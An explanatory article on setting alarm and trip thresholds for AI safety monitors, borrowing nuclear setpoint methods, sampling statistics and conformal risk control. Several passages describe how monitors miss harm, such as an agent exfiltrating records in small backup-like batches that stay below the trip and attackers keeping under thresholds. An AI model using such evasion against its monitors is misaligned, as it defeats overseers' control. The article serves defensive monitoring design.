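# Alarm and trip thresholds for AI monitors: setting safety margins inside a hard limit

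## What alarm and trip thresholds do

An alarm threshold is the reading at which a monitor alerts a person to check the system. A trip threshold is a more serious reading, at which the monitor automatically stops, blocks or restricts the system. Nuclear reactors, refineries and chemical plants have long used both, and developers now apply versions of them to chatbots, robots and software agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line). Both thresholds protect a hard limit, which is the level of harm, risk, temperature or pressure that the system must not exceed.

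A trip should be set below the hard limit because it takes time to work. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes a British refinery where new steam lines feed older carbon-steel pipework with a design temperature of 280 °C. Water sprays cool the steam before it reaches the older pipework, and if the sprays fail, a trip has to shut a valve. Suppose an engineer set that trip at exactly 280 °C. The temperature sensor sits in a protective sleeve, which typically delays the reading by 5 to 40 seconds. The valve then needs half a second to two seconds per inch of its size, so a ten-inch valve adds another 5 to 20 seconds. During that time, the pipe would be hotter than its design allows. If the sensor also read a few degrees low, the trip would not start until the steam was already a few degrees above the limit.

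AI monitors have both problems. A score that estimates how dangerous an agent's session is can be wrong, usually in ways that are harder to describe than a temperature sensor reading a few degrees low. The agent also keeps working while a reviewer opens the session or the software shuts it down.

### The scale

Picture a vertical scale with danger at the top. The monitored variable, meaning whatever number the monitor reads, moves up and down it.

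| Position, from the top | What happens there | What fills the gap below |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Nothing may go past it | The margin: reading error, effects nobody could measure beforehand, and growth of the danger while the automatic action takes hold |
| Trip threshold | The system acts automatically | Time for a person to respond to the alarm |
| Alarm threshold | A person looks and, if need be, acts | The operating margin: room for normal variation |
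| Normal range | Nothing | |

Some monitors run the other way up, with low readings meaning danger, and then the whole picture turns over.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives example values for several of these positions. It uses a simulated chemical plant to test whether language-model agents can do a plant operator's job when equipment fails. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and alarms go off before any trip. At 4.00 bar an automatic trip cuts the heating and opens the vents, and at 4.35 bar a second trip also throttles the feed to 40% and stops the plant. These values are specific to the simulation, and the paper warns against copying them. One fault in the test is a large reading error in which the pressure gauge reads 1.2 bar too low, so a true 4.2 bar, already past the first trip, appears as the normal 3.0. The fault does not affect the trips because the simulation lets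 them read the true pressure directly, which is not possible in a real plant or an AI monitor.

The trip protects the plant from harm, and an earlier alarm can prevent the trip by allowing an operator or agent to step in first. In the same experiment, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no one intervened, at an estimated cost of $399,000. When agents intervened early and a further mechanism checked their proposals, the number of stops fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models. The figures don't support more than this general point, because simulated time was paused while each agent decided, whereas a real fault would continue to develop.

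Stopping can also be unsafe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that immediately halting a robot while it is balancing or carrying a load can itself cause an accident. It recommends moving the robot to whichever state is least risky for its task instead, so "trip" here covers restricting a system as well as switching it off.

A limit can also leave no room for a workable alarm threshold. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) require an alarm to sit above the highest normal reading and far enough below the limit to absorb the reading error and any growth before the response is complete. In their example, a robot's error in judging its own position must not exceed 0.50 m. The error is normally up to 0.10 m and grows by 0.02 m a day, and maintenance is seven days away, so the alarm can be set no higher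 than 0.36 m. If the error grew by 0.08 m a day, it would grow by 0.56 m in seven days, which is more than the entire 0.50 m allowed, and no alarm threshold would work. Yang and colleagues treat this as a design fault. The remedy is to slow the growth, speed up the response or narrow the conditions in which the robot operates, rather than to adjust the threshold.

### Single cases and running rates

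AI monitors read two rather different sorts of number, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Some monitors score a single case, such as one answer, one session or one attempted action. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tracks a safety signal while a language model writes its output, and flags the output at the first step where the signal drops below a fixed threshold. The operator can then halt that answer, pass it to a stronger checker or send it to a human reviewer, without interrupting other users' answers.

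The other sort is a running rate for a whole deployment, such as harmful answers per week. A high rate is a reason to restrict the whole service. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that uses both sorts, halting its diagnosis recommendations if its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. Confidence can come from a single diagnosis, but computing an error rate takes many diagnoses, and somebody must first find out which ones were wrong.

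Whether a threshold applies to a single case or to a rate affects what a trip can achieve. A trip on a single case can prevent that harm, and if it is mistaken, one user loses one session. A rate trips only after the harmful answers behind it have gone out, so the trip protects only later users, and a mistaken trip inconveniences all of them. But a rate can reveal a problem that no single score shows, including a failure of the single-case monitor itself.

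Yang and colleagues also distinguish thresholds that follow from a safety analysis, such as the minimum distance between a robot and a person, from those that people can set only by observing what is normal. How often humans normally have to take over from a robot depends on the site, the tasks and the staff, so no analysis sets the rate that counts as abnormal. Yang and colleagues want the difference kept visible so that nobody relaxes a limit set by safety analysis just to stop an annoying alarm.

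### Two invented examples

Example A is an invented single-case monitor, and its numbers are also invented. A company runs software agents for its customers, and a monitor gives each session a risk score between 0 and 1, which it updates as the session goes on. A harmful session is one in which the agent does serious damage, for instance by copying private records to an outside server. A reviewer looks at the session when its score reaches the alarm threshold, and the software stops the session if the score reaches the higher trip threshold.

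The hard limit in Example A is that at most 5% of harmful sessions may pass the trip, so the trip must stop at least 190 out of 200 harmful sessions. This limit is a share of sessions, not a score, so the company has to compute the threshold score that meets it. To do this, it needs a calibration set of past sessions that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless.

Example B, also invented, concerns a running rate. A chatbot is allowed at most 1 harmful answer per 1,000. Each week the operator draws a random audit sample of 50,000 answers from live traffic, and auditors check them with a method that is more reliable than the everyday monitor but much more expensive. The auditors find 80% of the harmful answers in the sample, which comes to 15 in a normal week. If the number found in a week reaches the alarm threshold, someone reviews those answers to see what they have in common.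 If it reaches the trip threshold, the service automatically disables some of its functions until the cause is clear.

Here the hard limit can be converted into a number of finds, as long as the operator corrects for the harmful answers the auditors miss. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain 50 harmful answers and the auditors would find 40 on average, so the limit corresponds to 40 finds. If an operator forgot the correction and put the limit at 50 finds, the sample would contain about 62 harmful answers when the count reached it, or 1.25 per 1,000, which is a quarter over the limit. The normal 15 finds correspond to roughly 19 harmful answers, or 0.375 per 1,000. The alarm and trip thresholds both have to fit between 15 and 40 finds, and chance alone will move the weekly count up and down within that range.

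### Misses, false alarms and distribution shift

A miss is a harmful case that the monitor does not act on. In Example A, an agent might copy customer records out in small batches, with file names that look like backups. Each step looks routine, so the score stays around 0.4 and never reaches the trip threshold.

A false trip is the opposite mistake, in which the software stops a session where nothing was wrong. For example, a user asks the agent to delete ten thousand old test files, and the score rises past the trip threshold. If the score had reached only the alarm threshold, a reviewer would have spent a few minutes on a false alarm.

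Lowering a threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. *CURA* (2026) gives figures for this trade-off in agents that operate a computer. Its monitor keeps a running total of warning signs that rises over suspicious steps and falls over ordinary ones. With the threshold at 42.70, the monitor flagged 2.4% of successful runs and caught 28.2% of failing ones. At 16.97 the figures were 6.6% and 42.3%, and at 5.47 they were 15.9% and 60.6%. Even the most sensitive setting missed about 39% of failing runs, nearly eight times the share that Example A permits, though the comparison is loose because a failed run need not be harmful. The false-alarm rates are probably too low, if anything, because they come from the same runs used to set the thresholds.

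Sources disagree about how many false alarms to accept. According to the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025), high-reliability organisations set their threshold for intervening very low, will stop work over a weak signal, and accept far more false alarms than process plants commonly do. Yang and colleagues counter that operators eventually stop attending to alarms they cannot act on, and they class a steady stream of such alarms as a defect in the monitor. The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because UKOPA is describing organisations that investigate each signal. A low alarm threshold reduces misses only while someone is still checking the alarms, and an AI company with millions of sessions and a handful of reviewers cannot take that for granted.

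Even when an alarm is right about the danger, it helps only if a useful response can follow. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, counts an alarm as useful only if it arrives while an effective intervention is still available and if intervening, including its downsides, is better than letting the robot continue.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a monitor was calibrated on and those it meets in use. Suppose the company in Example A calibrated its monitor on programmers' sessions and then opened the agent to accountants. Stealing a payroll file looks much like exporting a spreadsheet, which accountants do all day. Harmful sessions now tend to score lower, so more than 5% of them fall below the unchanged threshold, and the monitor's readings don't reveal the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alert thresholds at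 regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and again after any significant shift. That is sensible, but until someone notices the shift or the next scheduled date arrives, the only protection is the margin the company left at the start.

### From reactors to AI monitors

The two-tier practice comes from industries where passing the limit can kill people. US reactor law has had a rule on the subject since 1968, and the current text, in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires operators to choose automatic settings so that the protective action corrects the situation "before a safety limit is exceeded". If a reactor does exceed a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the regulator's permission. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the law covers automatic alarms as well as automatic protective devices, and it accepts manual action as protection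 if it comes in time, which in effect gives the alarm tier a legal basis. Operators learned the need for a margin partly through mistakes. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US nuclear regulator, records operational problems caused by too little allowance for instrument drift. Process plants use much the same arrangement. HSE's *Control systems*, from the British workplace-safety regulator, lists alarm, protection and process control systems as the usual means of keeping a plant within its limits.

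For AI monitors, this approach is partly established practice and partly an analogy. Thresholds on scores and error rates that trigger an automatic action or a human review already appear in published guidance and in working research systems. AI developers would mostly be borrowing the engineer's practice of calculating the margin from a list of known errors. That calculation relies on the physics of pressure and the gauge's specification, and the risk score of a chatbot session has no equivalent of either. AI monitors also face adversaries. The Alan Turing Institute warns that sophisticated attacks can stay below the thresholds while the damage accumulates, and people who want to misuse a system have good reason to find out where its thresholds lie. The reactor method still gives a reviewer the right list of gaps to ask about, but the sizes of those gaps have to be established with separate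 evidence for AI monitors.

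## Computing the trip threshold from known errors

Reactor engineers compute a trip threshold, or setpoint, by starting from the hard limit and subtracting an allowance for everything that could make the trip act late. They adopted a formal method after repeated mistakes. One commenter in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) recalls that the abnormal event US plants reported most often between January 1972 and June 1973 was a setpoint that had drifted outside its permitted range. The preface to the International Society of Automation's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) attributes most of these cases to margins that were too small. Some plants had set the trip exactly equal to the limit in their licence.

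The pressure figures below come from Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) for its mPower reactor. They illustrate the method and do not describe a real plant.

### From the safety limit to the setpoint

The safety limit is the highest of the limits, and the plant may not legally exceed it. The analytical limit is lower. It is the value at which the automatic action has to begin to keep the plant within the safety limit. Engineers find the analytical limit by simulating accidents. It already allows for the response time, including process delays, slow instruments and the time the control rods take to enter the core. It normally leaves out instrument error, because the simulation uses the true pressure or temperature.

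The two limits often apply to different quantities. Another commenter explained to NRC that a safety analysis might assume the trip starts at a certain coolant temperature, then work out how far every other quantity rises before the reactor is under control. There are few safety limits, and sensors often cannot directly measure the quantities they apply to. NRC left this explanation out of its guide because the safety analysis was outside the guide's scope. The explanation is still useful for AI monitors, because someone also has to convert the hard limit into a reading, as in Examples A and B, before subtracting any margin.

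For a quantity that is dangerous when high, the rest of the method is three subtractions:

- limiting trip setpoint = analytical limit − channel uncertainty
- nominal trip setpoint = analytical limit − (channel uncertainty + judgement margin)
- operating margin = nominal trip setpoint − highest normal reading

A channel is the chain from the sensor to the device that starts the automatic action, and the channel uncertainty is the total error of that chain. The limiting trip setpoint is the highest setting that still allows for every known error. Technicians set the instrument to the nominal trip setpoint, which is lower by an amount the engineer chooses. "Judgement margin" is a clearer name for that amount than Babcock & Wilcox's term, "margin", because the amount is only part of the distance between the trip and the hard limit.

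### Why some errors add in full and others don't

Suppose a gauge has two random errors, one of up to 3 psi (pounds per square inch) in either direction and one of up to 4 psi. The reading can be off by 7 psi only if both errors reach their extremes at once and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, that rarely happens, so the engineer allows √(3² + 4²) = 5 psi instead of 7.

Allowances for independent errors can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares because the variances of independent errors add. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. For two errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the total is σ₁² + σ₂², plus a term that measures how far the errors move together, which is zero when they are independent. If each allowance is two standard deviations, the combined allowance is 2√(σ₁²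 + σ₂²), which equals the square root of the sum of the squared allowances. This method fails if one allowance is two standard deviations and another is three, so the ISA standard requires the same number of standard deviations for all of them.

A bias is an error that always points the same way. If the engineer knows its size and direction, a technician can correct it during calibration and it drops out of the sum. Otherwise it counts in full, because there is no chance of it cancelling anything. With a random error of 3 psi and a bias of 4 psi, the allowance is 7 psi. If the direction of the bias is unknown, Babcock & Wilcox assume the worse one. They treat errors that don't follow a bell curve in the same way. Random errors with a common cause get simple addition first, and their total then goes under the square root as a single error. The whole formula is:

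channel uncertainty = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + biases

### 95/95 and the bounding estimate

The formula requires a size for each error. In Regulatory Guide 1.105, the NRC endorses the ISA standard's rule that the allowance for each random error must cover the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence. The 95% probability means that at least 95% of individual errors must fall within the allowance. The 95% confidence is required because an engineer estimates the allowance from a limited number of tests, which may by chance show smaller errors than usual. The method must therefore give a large enough allowance at least 95% of the time.

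The allowance is therefore larger when data are scarce. For a normally distributed error that matters in only one direction, standard statistical tables give an allowance of 1.645 standard deviations when the standard deviation is known exactly. If the engineer has to estimate the standard deviation, the multiplier rises to about 2.2 with 30 readings and about 2.9 with ten.

The trip acts on single readings, so the allowance has to cover their scatter. A confidence interval for the average error, which is easy to confuse with this allowance, can be too narrow. After thousands of tests, an engineer might know a gauge's average error to within a fraction of a psi, while single readings still scatter by 14 psi.

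As a shortcut, Babcock & Wilcox assume that a manufacturer's published accuracy represents two standard deviations and accept it as a 95/95 figure. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a bell curve, but the second 95, the confidence level, depends on how many instruments the manufacturer tested, and checking that number is not part of the shortcut.

When there are too few data for a statistical estimate, the ISA standard calls for a bounding estimate, a deliberately pessimistic value, and the engineer must document the reasons for it. The calculation then treats the bounding estimate like any other 95/95 term. As a commenter reminded NRC, the standard does not allow bounding estimates for drift or for an instrument's basic accuracy, for which engineers should have data.

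NRC applies the 95/95 rule to each instrument channel separately and relies on both the rule and the plant's redundant channels for adequate protection. So the rule does not mean that one reactor trip in twenty fails. NRC traces the 95/95 figure to its rule on storing nuclear fuel.

### The pressure example

The example channel measures pressures from 100 to 1,200 psig (psi above atmospheric pressure), a span of 1,100 psi. The analytical limit is 1,047.0 psig, and normal pressure goes up to 892.0 psig. Babcock & Wilcox assume no biases and that all the errors are independent.

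| Source of error | Allowance (psi) | Share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: temperature, humidity, radiation, vibration | 27.50 | 76.8% |
| Drift between calibrations | 13.75 | 19.2% |
| Tolerance when technicians set the instrument | 5.50 | 3.1% |
| Basic accuracy of the sensor | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of the digital protection system | 1.10 | 0.1% |
| Test equipment | 0.69 | under 0.1% |
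| Power supply | 0.55 | under 0.1% |

The squares add up to 985.1, and the square root is 31.4 psi. Simple addition would have given 51.8 psi. Subtracting 31.4 from 1047.0 gives a limiting trip setpoint of 1015.6 psig. Babcock & Wilcox then subtract a judgement margin of 55.0 psi, which gives a nominal trip setpoint of 960.6 psig. This leaves an operating margin of 68.6 psi above the highest normal pressure.

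The environmental term, at 27.5 psi, contributes most to the channel uncertainty. Babcock & Wilcox set it "conservatively" at 2.5% of the span and checked that this was pessimistic compared with the manufacturer's data, so it is close to a bounding estimate. Without it, the channel uncertainty would fall from 31.4 to 15.1 psi, whereas leaving out the four smallest terms would change the result by less than 0.2 psi. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on the environmental term.

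The limiting setpoint also depends on how the engineer classifies the environmental term. If the environmental effect always pushed the reading down, it would be a bias and would be added in full. The uncertainty would then be 15.1 + 27.5 = 42.6 psi, and the limiting setpoint would be about 1004.4 psig, some 11 psi lower than before.

The 55.0 psi judgement margin would easily cover those 11 psi. It is larger than the whole computed uncertainty and makes up 64% of the distance between the analytical limit and the setpoint. Babcock & Wilcox set it by engineering judgement to cover rounding and the assumptions behind the other figures. They have no fixed rule for its size, but it must be at least as large as the movement they expect between tests, which is 15.1 psi here. They chose 5% of the span, more than three times that minimum.

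The calculation is still useful. From the 31.4 psi, the engineer can see how much of the distance the known errors take up and how much is left for errors that nobody listed. But quoting the setpoint to a tenth of a psi makes it look more precise than it is, because the largest number in the calculation is a round 5%.

### Which value is the legal limit?

US law requires a reactor's licence to state the "limiting safety system setting" for its important automatic protections. The NRC acknowledged in a 2014 draft guide that the regulations do not define "settings". Engineers disputed for years whether the phrase refers to the trip setpoint or the allowable value, which is the furthest the setpoint may have moved when technicians next test it. In the pressure example, the allowable value is 975.7 psig, or 15.1 psi above the nominal setpoint.

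The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the regulator, described the disagreement in *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999). The 1994 edition of the ISA standard accepted the trip setpoint, the allowable value or both. NRC staff had chosen the allowable value for their standard licence wording. The reactor builder Westinghouse argued that only the trip setpoint was acceptable, because technicians control the value they set on an instrument but not the value they later find there. Everyone involved agreed that the disagreement did not affect safety.

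The allowable value was practical because some movement between tests is normal. NRC (2004) explained in its standard wording that using the trip setpoint as the pass mark for a tested instrument would be "overly restrictive" and would create compliance problems over harmless changes.

NRC staff later reversed their position and held that the limiting trip setpoint is the legal setting. The Technical Specifications Task Force, which drafts standard licence wording, explained the staff's reasoning in a 2007 draft. If technicians find an instrument below the allowable value and leave it there, the next period's drift starts from that point, but the calculation assumed that it would start from the setpoint. The industry did not share the concern but accepted a compromise under which technicians must reset the instrument after each test. The NRC had meanwhile told the industry's lobby group that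 the matter needed no immediate safety action (NRC, 2006).

According to NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications* (2010), the final version requires a plant that changes its setpoints to document how it calculated each value, including the limiting setpoint, the nominal setpoint and the allowable value. Confusion over which value is the legal setting continued after the compromise. A 2012 Babcock & Wilcox report calls the allowable value the legal setting in one section but gives that label to the limiting trip setpoint in an appendix.

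An AI company's policy can have the same ambiguity. "The monitor trips at 0.80" could refer to the number in the configuration file or to the highest score that any test session may reach before the software stops it. The two differ whenever the software acts late, so the policy should specify which one is binding.

### A first trip threshold for Example B

In Example B, the auditors find 40 harmful answers a week on average when the chatbot is exactly at its hard limit, and 15 in a normal week. The analytical limit is 40 finds, with no allowance yet for harm that continues while the auditors are counting. The known error is chance, because a random sample may contain fewer harmful answers than the traffic as a whole would suggest.

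The count follows a Poisson distribution when each of many answers has a small, independent chance of being a find. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* finds is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, and the standard deviation is √λ. At the limit of 40 finds, the standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3. Only a count that is low by chance is dangerous here, so the one-sided multiplier of 1.645 applies, and the reactor method gives a threshold of 40 − 1.645 × 6.3 = 29.6.

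The exact calculation gives the same result. The probabilities of 0 to 29 finds add up to 4.3%, so a trip threshold of 30 finds has a 4.3% chance of missing a week at the limit. At 31 the chance rises to 6.2%, so 30 is the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of such weeks.

| Trip at | Chance of missing a week at the limit | False trips in normal weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 finds | 48% | 1 in 15 million |
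| 35 finds | 19% | 1 in 137,000 |
| 31 finds | 6.2% | 1 in 5,100 |
| 30 finds | 4.3% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 28 finds | 1.9% | 1 in 580 |
| 25 finds | 0.4% | 1 in 90 |

In the first row, the trip is set at the limit itself, with no margin, and would miss almost half of the weeks in which the chatbot was at the limit. With the trip set at 30 finds, normal weeks would produce a false trip about once in 46 years. At that setting, a chatbot that stayed at the limit for two weeks in a row would have about a 0.2% chance of not being tripped in either week, though it would have given two weeks of harmful answers by then.

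An earlier NRC draft appeared to require a 97.5% chance of tripping in time, because it applied a two-sided calculation to a danger that lies on only one side. In a 2014 letter, which a commenter quoted to NRC in 2020, the reactor builder GE Hitachi objected that the stricter figure would hardly improve safety and could add many spurious trips. NRC dropped that draft and endorsed the 2018 standard. In Example B, the stricter figure would lower the trip from 30 finds to 28. The row for 28 finds shows that missed weeks would fall from 4.3% to 1.9%, while false trips would become four times as frequent, though still only about one in 11 years. GE Hitachi's objection would matter little for this chatbot, because it has more operating margin than it needs.

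Reducing a measurement error is often better than leaving a margin for it. The comments to NRC list 26 nuclear plants that fitted more accurate flow meters and got permission to raise their power by up to 1.7%. NRC rejected a 2006 request from the LaSalle plant in Illinois to raise a cooling-water limit from 100 to 101.5 °F based on better thermometers, because the plant had not shown that the thermometers were accurate enough. These cases concern operating limits rather than trip setpoints, but a smaller error allows a smaller margin for either.

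In Example B, a larger sample would make the measurement more precise. With 200,000 audited answers a week instead of 50,000, the limit would correspond to 160 finds and the trip threshold could be set at 139. That is 87% of the limit, compared with 75% for the smaller sample. The extra room would require four times as much auditing.

The threshold of 30 finds is equivalent to the limiting trip setpoint and doesn't yet include a judgement margin. The operator can't use the ratio from the pressure example, where Babcock & Wilcox's judgement margin was 1.75 times the computed uncertainty. That ratio would lower the trip by another 17 or 18 finds, to 12 or 13, which is below the count in a normal week.

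### Where the analogy weakens

Sampling error is the best understood error in Example B, because the operator creates it by drawing answers at random. The auditors' success rate of 80% is less certain, because it isn't backed by a manufacturer's specification. If the true rate is 70%, a chatbot at its limit would produce only 35 finds a week, and a trip at 30 would miss 17.7% of those weeks instead of 4.3%.

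A low success rate pushes every week's count down, so this error is a bias and belongs outside the square root. An operator who took 70% as a bounding estimate would start from 35 finds and get a trip threshold of 26, with a 4.9% chance of missing a week at the limit and a false trip about every three years. That is workable, but the 70% is a judgement, whereas in a reactor calculation engineers should have data on the instrument's basic accuracy.

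Errors in AI monitoring also tend to have common causes. Suppose the operator of Example B sampled whole conversations to save time, and harmful answers came in pairs within a conversation, so the auditors found both or neither. The averages would stay at 40 and 15, but the counts would vary more. A trip threshold of 30 would then miss 10.5% of weeks at the limit and cause a false trip about every two years instead of every 46 years. The Poisson figures hold only if the operator samples individual answers.

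Shared causes of failure also weaken redundancy. If two monitors each miss 5% of harmful sessions and their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of harmful sessions. Two monitors built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples, may well fail on the same sessions, and in the worst case the pair still misses 5%. The NRC can accept 95/95 for each channel because other channels back it up. An AI company with one monitor, or two similar ones, should not assume that 95% gives it the same protection.

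The shape of the errors causes a different problem in Example A. Suppose 93 of every 100 harmful sessions score around 0.9, and the other seven are quiet thefts that score around 0.4. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of all 100 is 0.865 and the standard deviation is 0.13. If the company assumed a bell curve, it would set the trip at 0.865 − 1.645 × 0.13, or about 0.65, and expect 5% of harmful sessions to fall below it. But 7% would, which breaks the company's limit. Using two standard deviations instead would lower the trip to 0.60 and still catch none of the seven. The company can't tell from the average and standard deviation that there are two groups, so it has to look at the individual scores of the harmful sessions.

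## Calibrating the trip threshold on labelled cases

The company in Example A could not rely on a bell curve, because the average and standard deviation hid the seven quiet thefts in every hundred harmful sessions. It can use ranks instead, which require no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each harmful session in the calibration set, the company records the highest score reached before the session did damage, then sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If it sets the trip threshold at the fifth score, the software would have stopped every session except the four below it.

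The scores have to come from the monitor the company will use, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different on another monitor. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied when to stop a language model's reasoning early to save computing, and found that the threshold for a given risk of error varied widely between confidence signals. A company that retrains or replaces its monitor therefore has to calibrate again.

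The calibration cases should also be new to the monitor. If the monitor has learned from them, it will probably score them more accurately than new sessions, and the threshold will be too high. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, randomly splits the labelled cases in two, builds its score from one part and computes the threshold from the other.

### A guarantee on average

Suppose the calibration set contains 200 harmful sessions and the hard limit allows 5% of harmful sessions to pass the trip. Setting the trip at the eleventh-lowest score would miss ten of the 200, exactly 5%, but this is slightly too high a trip for new sessions. A new harmful session is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 positions around the 200 sorted scores, and 11 of those positions are below the eleventh-lowest score, so the expected miss rate is 11/201, or about 5.5%.

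Conformal risk control, a method from 2022, corrects for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives the formula for misses. If a candidate threshold misses a share R of the n harmful cases, and the target is ε, the threshold is acceptable when:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Since n × R is the number of misses, this is the same as (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. The company can apply it in three steps:

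1. Count how many harmful calibration sessions each candidate threshold would miss.
2. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is no more than ε.

For Example A, (misses + 1)/201 can be at most 0.05, which allows nine misses. The trip threshold is the tenth-lowest score, which gives an expected miss rate of 10/201, or 4.98%.

The same formula can limit false trips instead. The company then counts the harmless sessions that reach the threshold, and chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula. One threshold generally can't be tuned to both targets, so the company has to choose which error the guarantee covers. In Example A the hard limit is on misses, so the number of false trips has no guaranteed limit.

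Conformal risk control guarantees the miss rate only on average, over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. The company has just one, which may by chance contain too few low-scoring sessions. With the trip at the tenth-lowest of 200 scores, there is a 45% chance that the real miss rate is above 5%.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

High-probability control limits the chance that the real miss rate exceeds the target. The company picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate of each candidate threshold. At 95% confidence, the real miss rate exceeds this bound at most 5% of the time. The company then sets the trip at the highest threshold whose bound is within the target.

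For misses, which either happen or don't, the binomial distribution gives an exact version. If the real miss rate were ε, the probability of seeing m or fewer misses among n harmful cases would be:

P = Σ C(n, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to m

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The threshold passes at 95% confidence if P is no more than 0.05. With 200 sessions and a 5% limit, four misses give P = 0.026 and five give P = 0.062, so the company may accept at most four.

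| Rule | Misses accepted in 200 | Expected miss rate | Chance that the real rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 4.98% | 45% |
| High-probability control | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The stronger guarantee causes more false trips or requires more labelled cases. In Example A the difference in the threshold is usually small. About 14 of the 200 harmful sessions would be quiet thefts scoring around 0.4, so the fifth-lowest score would be roughly 0.39 and the tenth-lowest roughly 0.41. The difference matters when the calibration set happens to contain too few quiet thefts. About one set in ten would contain nine or fewer, which would push the tenth-lowest score above 0.8 and let every quiet theft through. The fifth-lowest score would rise above 0.8 in only about one set in 700.

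A guarantee on false alarms can make a threshold stricter than its target requires. The strictest threshold in *CURA*, the monitor for computer-use agents described earlier, had a target of 5% false alarms at 95% confidence, but it produced only 2.4% on the calibration runs, about half of its allowance.

The choice of bound can matter more than the confidence level. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses several bounds, including Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where δ is 1 minus the confidence level. Hoeffding's bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, including partial errors. With n = 200 harmful sessions and δ = 0.05, it adds 9.6 percentage points, so even a threshold with no misses would fail a 5% limit. To pass, the company would need 738 harmful sessions without a miss. Example A has only hits and misses, so the company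 should use the binomial calculation.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* also sets out a way to search for the threshold without picking one that passes only by chance. The method tests candidates in order from the strictest and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, each test can use the full 5% error allowance. For Example A, that means starting with a very low trip threshold and raising it until the bound exceeds 5%.

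### The smallest useful calibration set

The binomial calculation also gives the fewest harmful cases with which a company can support any claim at all. The best possible result is no misses. If the real miss rate were 5%, each harmful case would have a 95% chance of being caught, and n cases in a row would all be caught with probability 0.95^n. To claim 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, this probability has to be below 0.05:

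- 0.95^58 = 0.051, which is just too high
- 0.95^59 = 0.048, which is low enough

So the company needs 59 harmful cases. For a limit of 10%, the same calculation gives 0.90^28 = 0.052 and 0.90^29 = 0.047, so it needs 29. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299.

With 59 cases, the company has a 95/95 bound like the reactor engineers', but without assuming a bell curve. Such minimum sample sizes predate monitors for language models. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) traces the minimums for false alarms to Neyman–Pearson classification, a branch of statistics that caps one type of error while reducing the other as far as possible. *E-valuator*'s algorithm includes a check for too few cases.

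Conformal risk control can start with fewer cases. With no misses, the formula is 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05, so 19 harmful sessions are enough, or nine for a 10% limit. But 19 is too few for Example A, because the sample may include no quiet thefts. Since 93% of harmful sessions are loud, the chance that all 19 are loud is 0.93^19, or 25%. The lowest score would then be above 0.8, and the trip would miss all the quiet thefts. With 59 sessions, the chance that all are loud falls to 1.4%.

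A set of exactly 59 harmful cases is workable but fragile. It allows no misses, so the trip can be no higher than the lowest score in the set. If a reviewer has wrongly labelled a harmless session as harmful and it has the lowest score, that session sets the trip. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 93 harmful cases, two misses to 124 and four to 181. Labelling a few dozen more cases is probably better than using a trip that one mistake can determine.

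Harmful cases may be hard to find. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, 59 harmful sessions would be spread over about 590,000, and someone would have to recognise them without relying on the monitor that is being calibrated. A company may well stage attacks instead. That is quicker, but the guarantee then applies to staged attacks, and it carries over to real ones only if they get similar scores.

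### Results with language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* tested both kinds of control on language models' answers. Its first experiment used mathematics problems and counted a wrong solution as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, an older and smaller model, solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of a solution. The other two experiments used sets of harmful conversations. One set came from people deliberately attacking a chatbot, and the other, FineHarm, consisted of single exchanges.

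The study compared four monitors using the same scores and calibration cases. Two used a single threshold, set by conformal risk control in one and by high-probability control in the other. The other two were versions of *E-valuator*, which estimates at each step how much more the scores so far resemble those of a failing run than those of a successful one, and raises an alarm when that evidence is strong enough.

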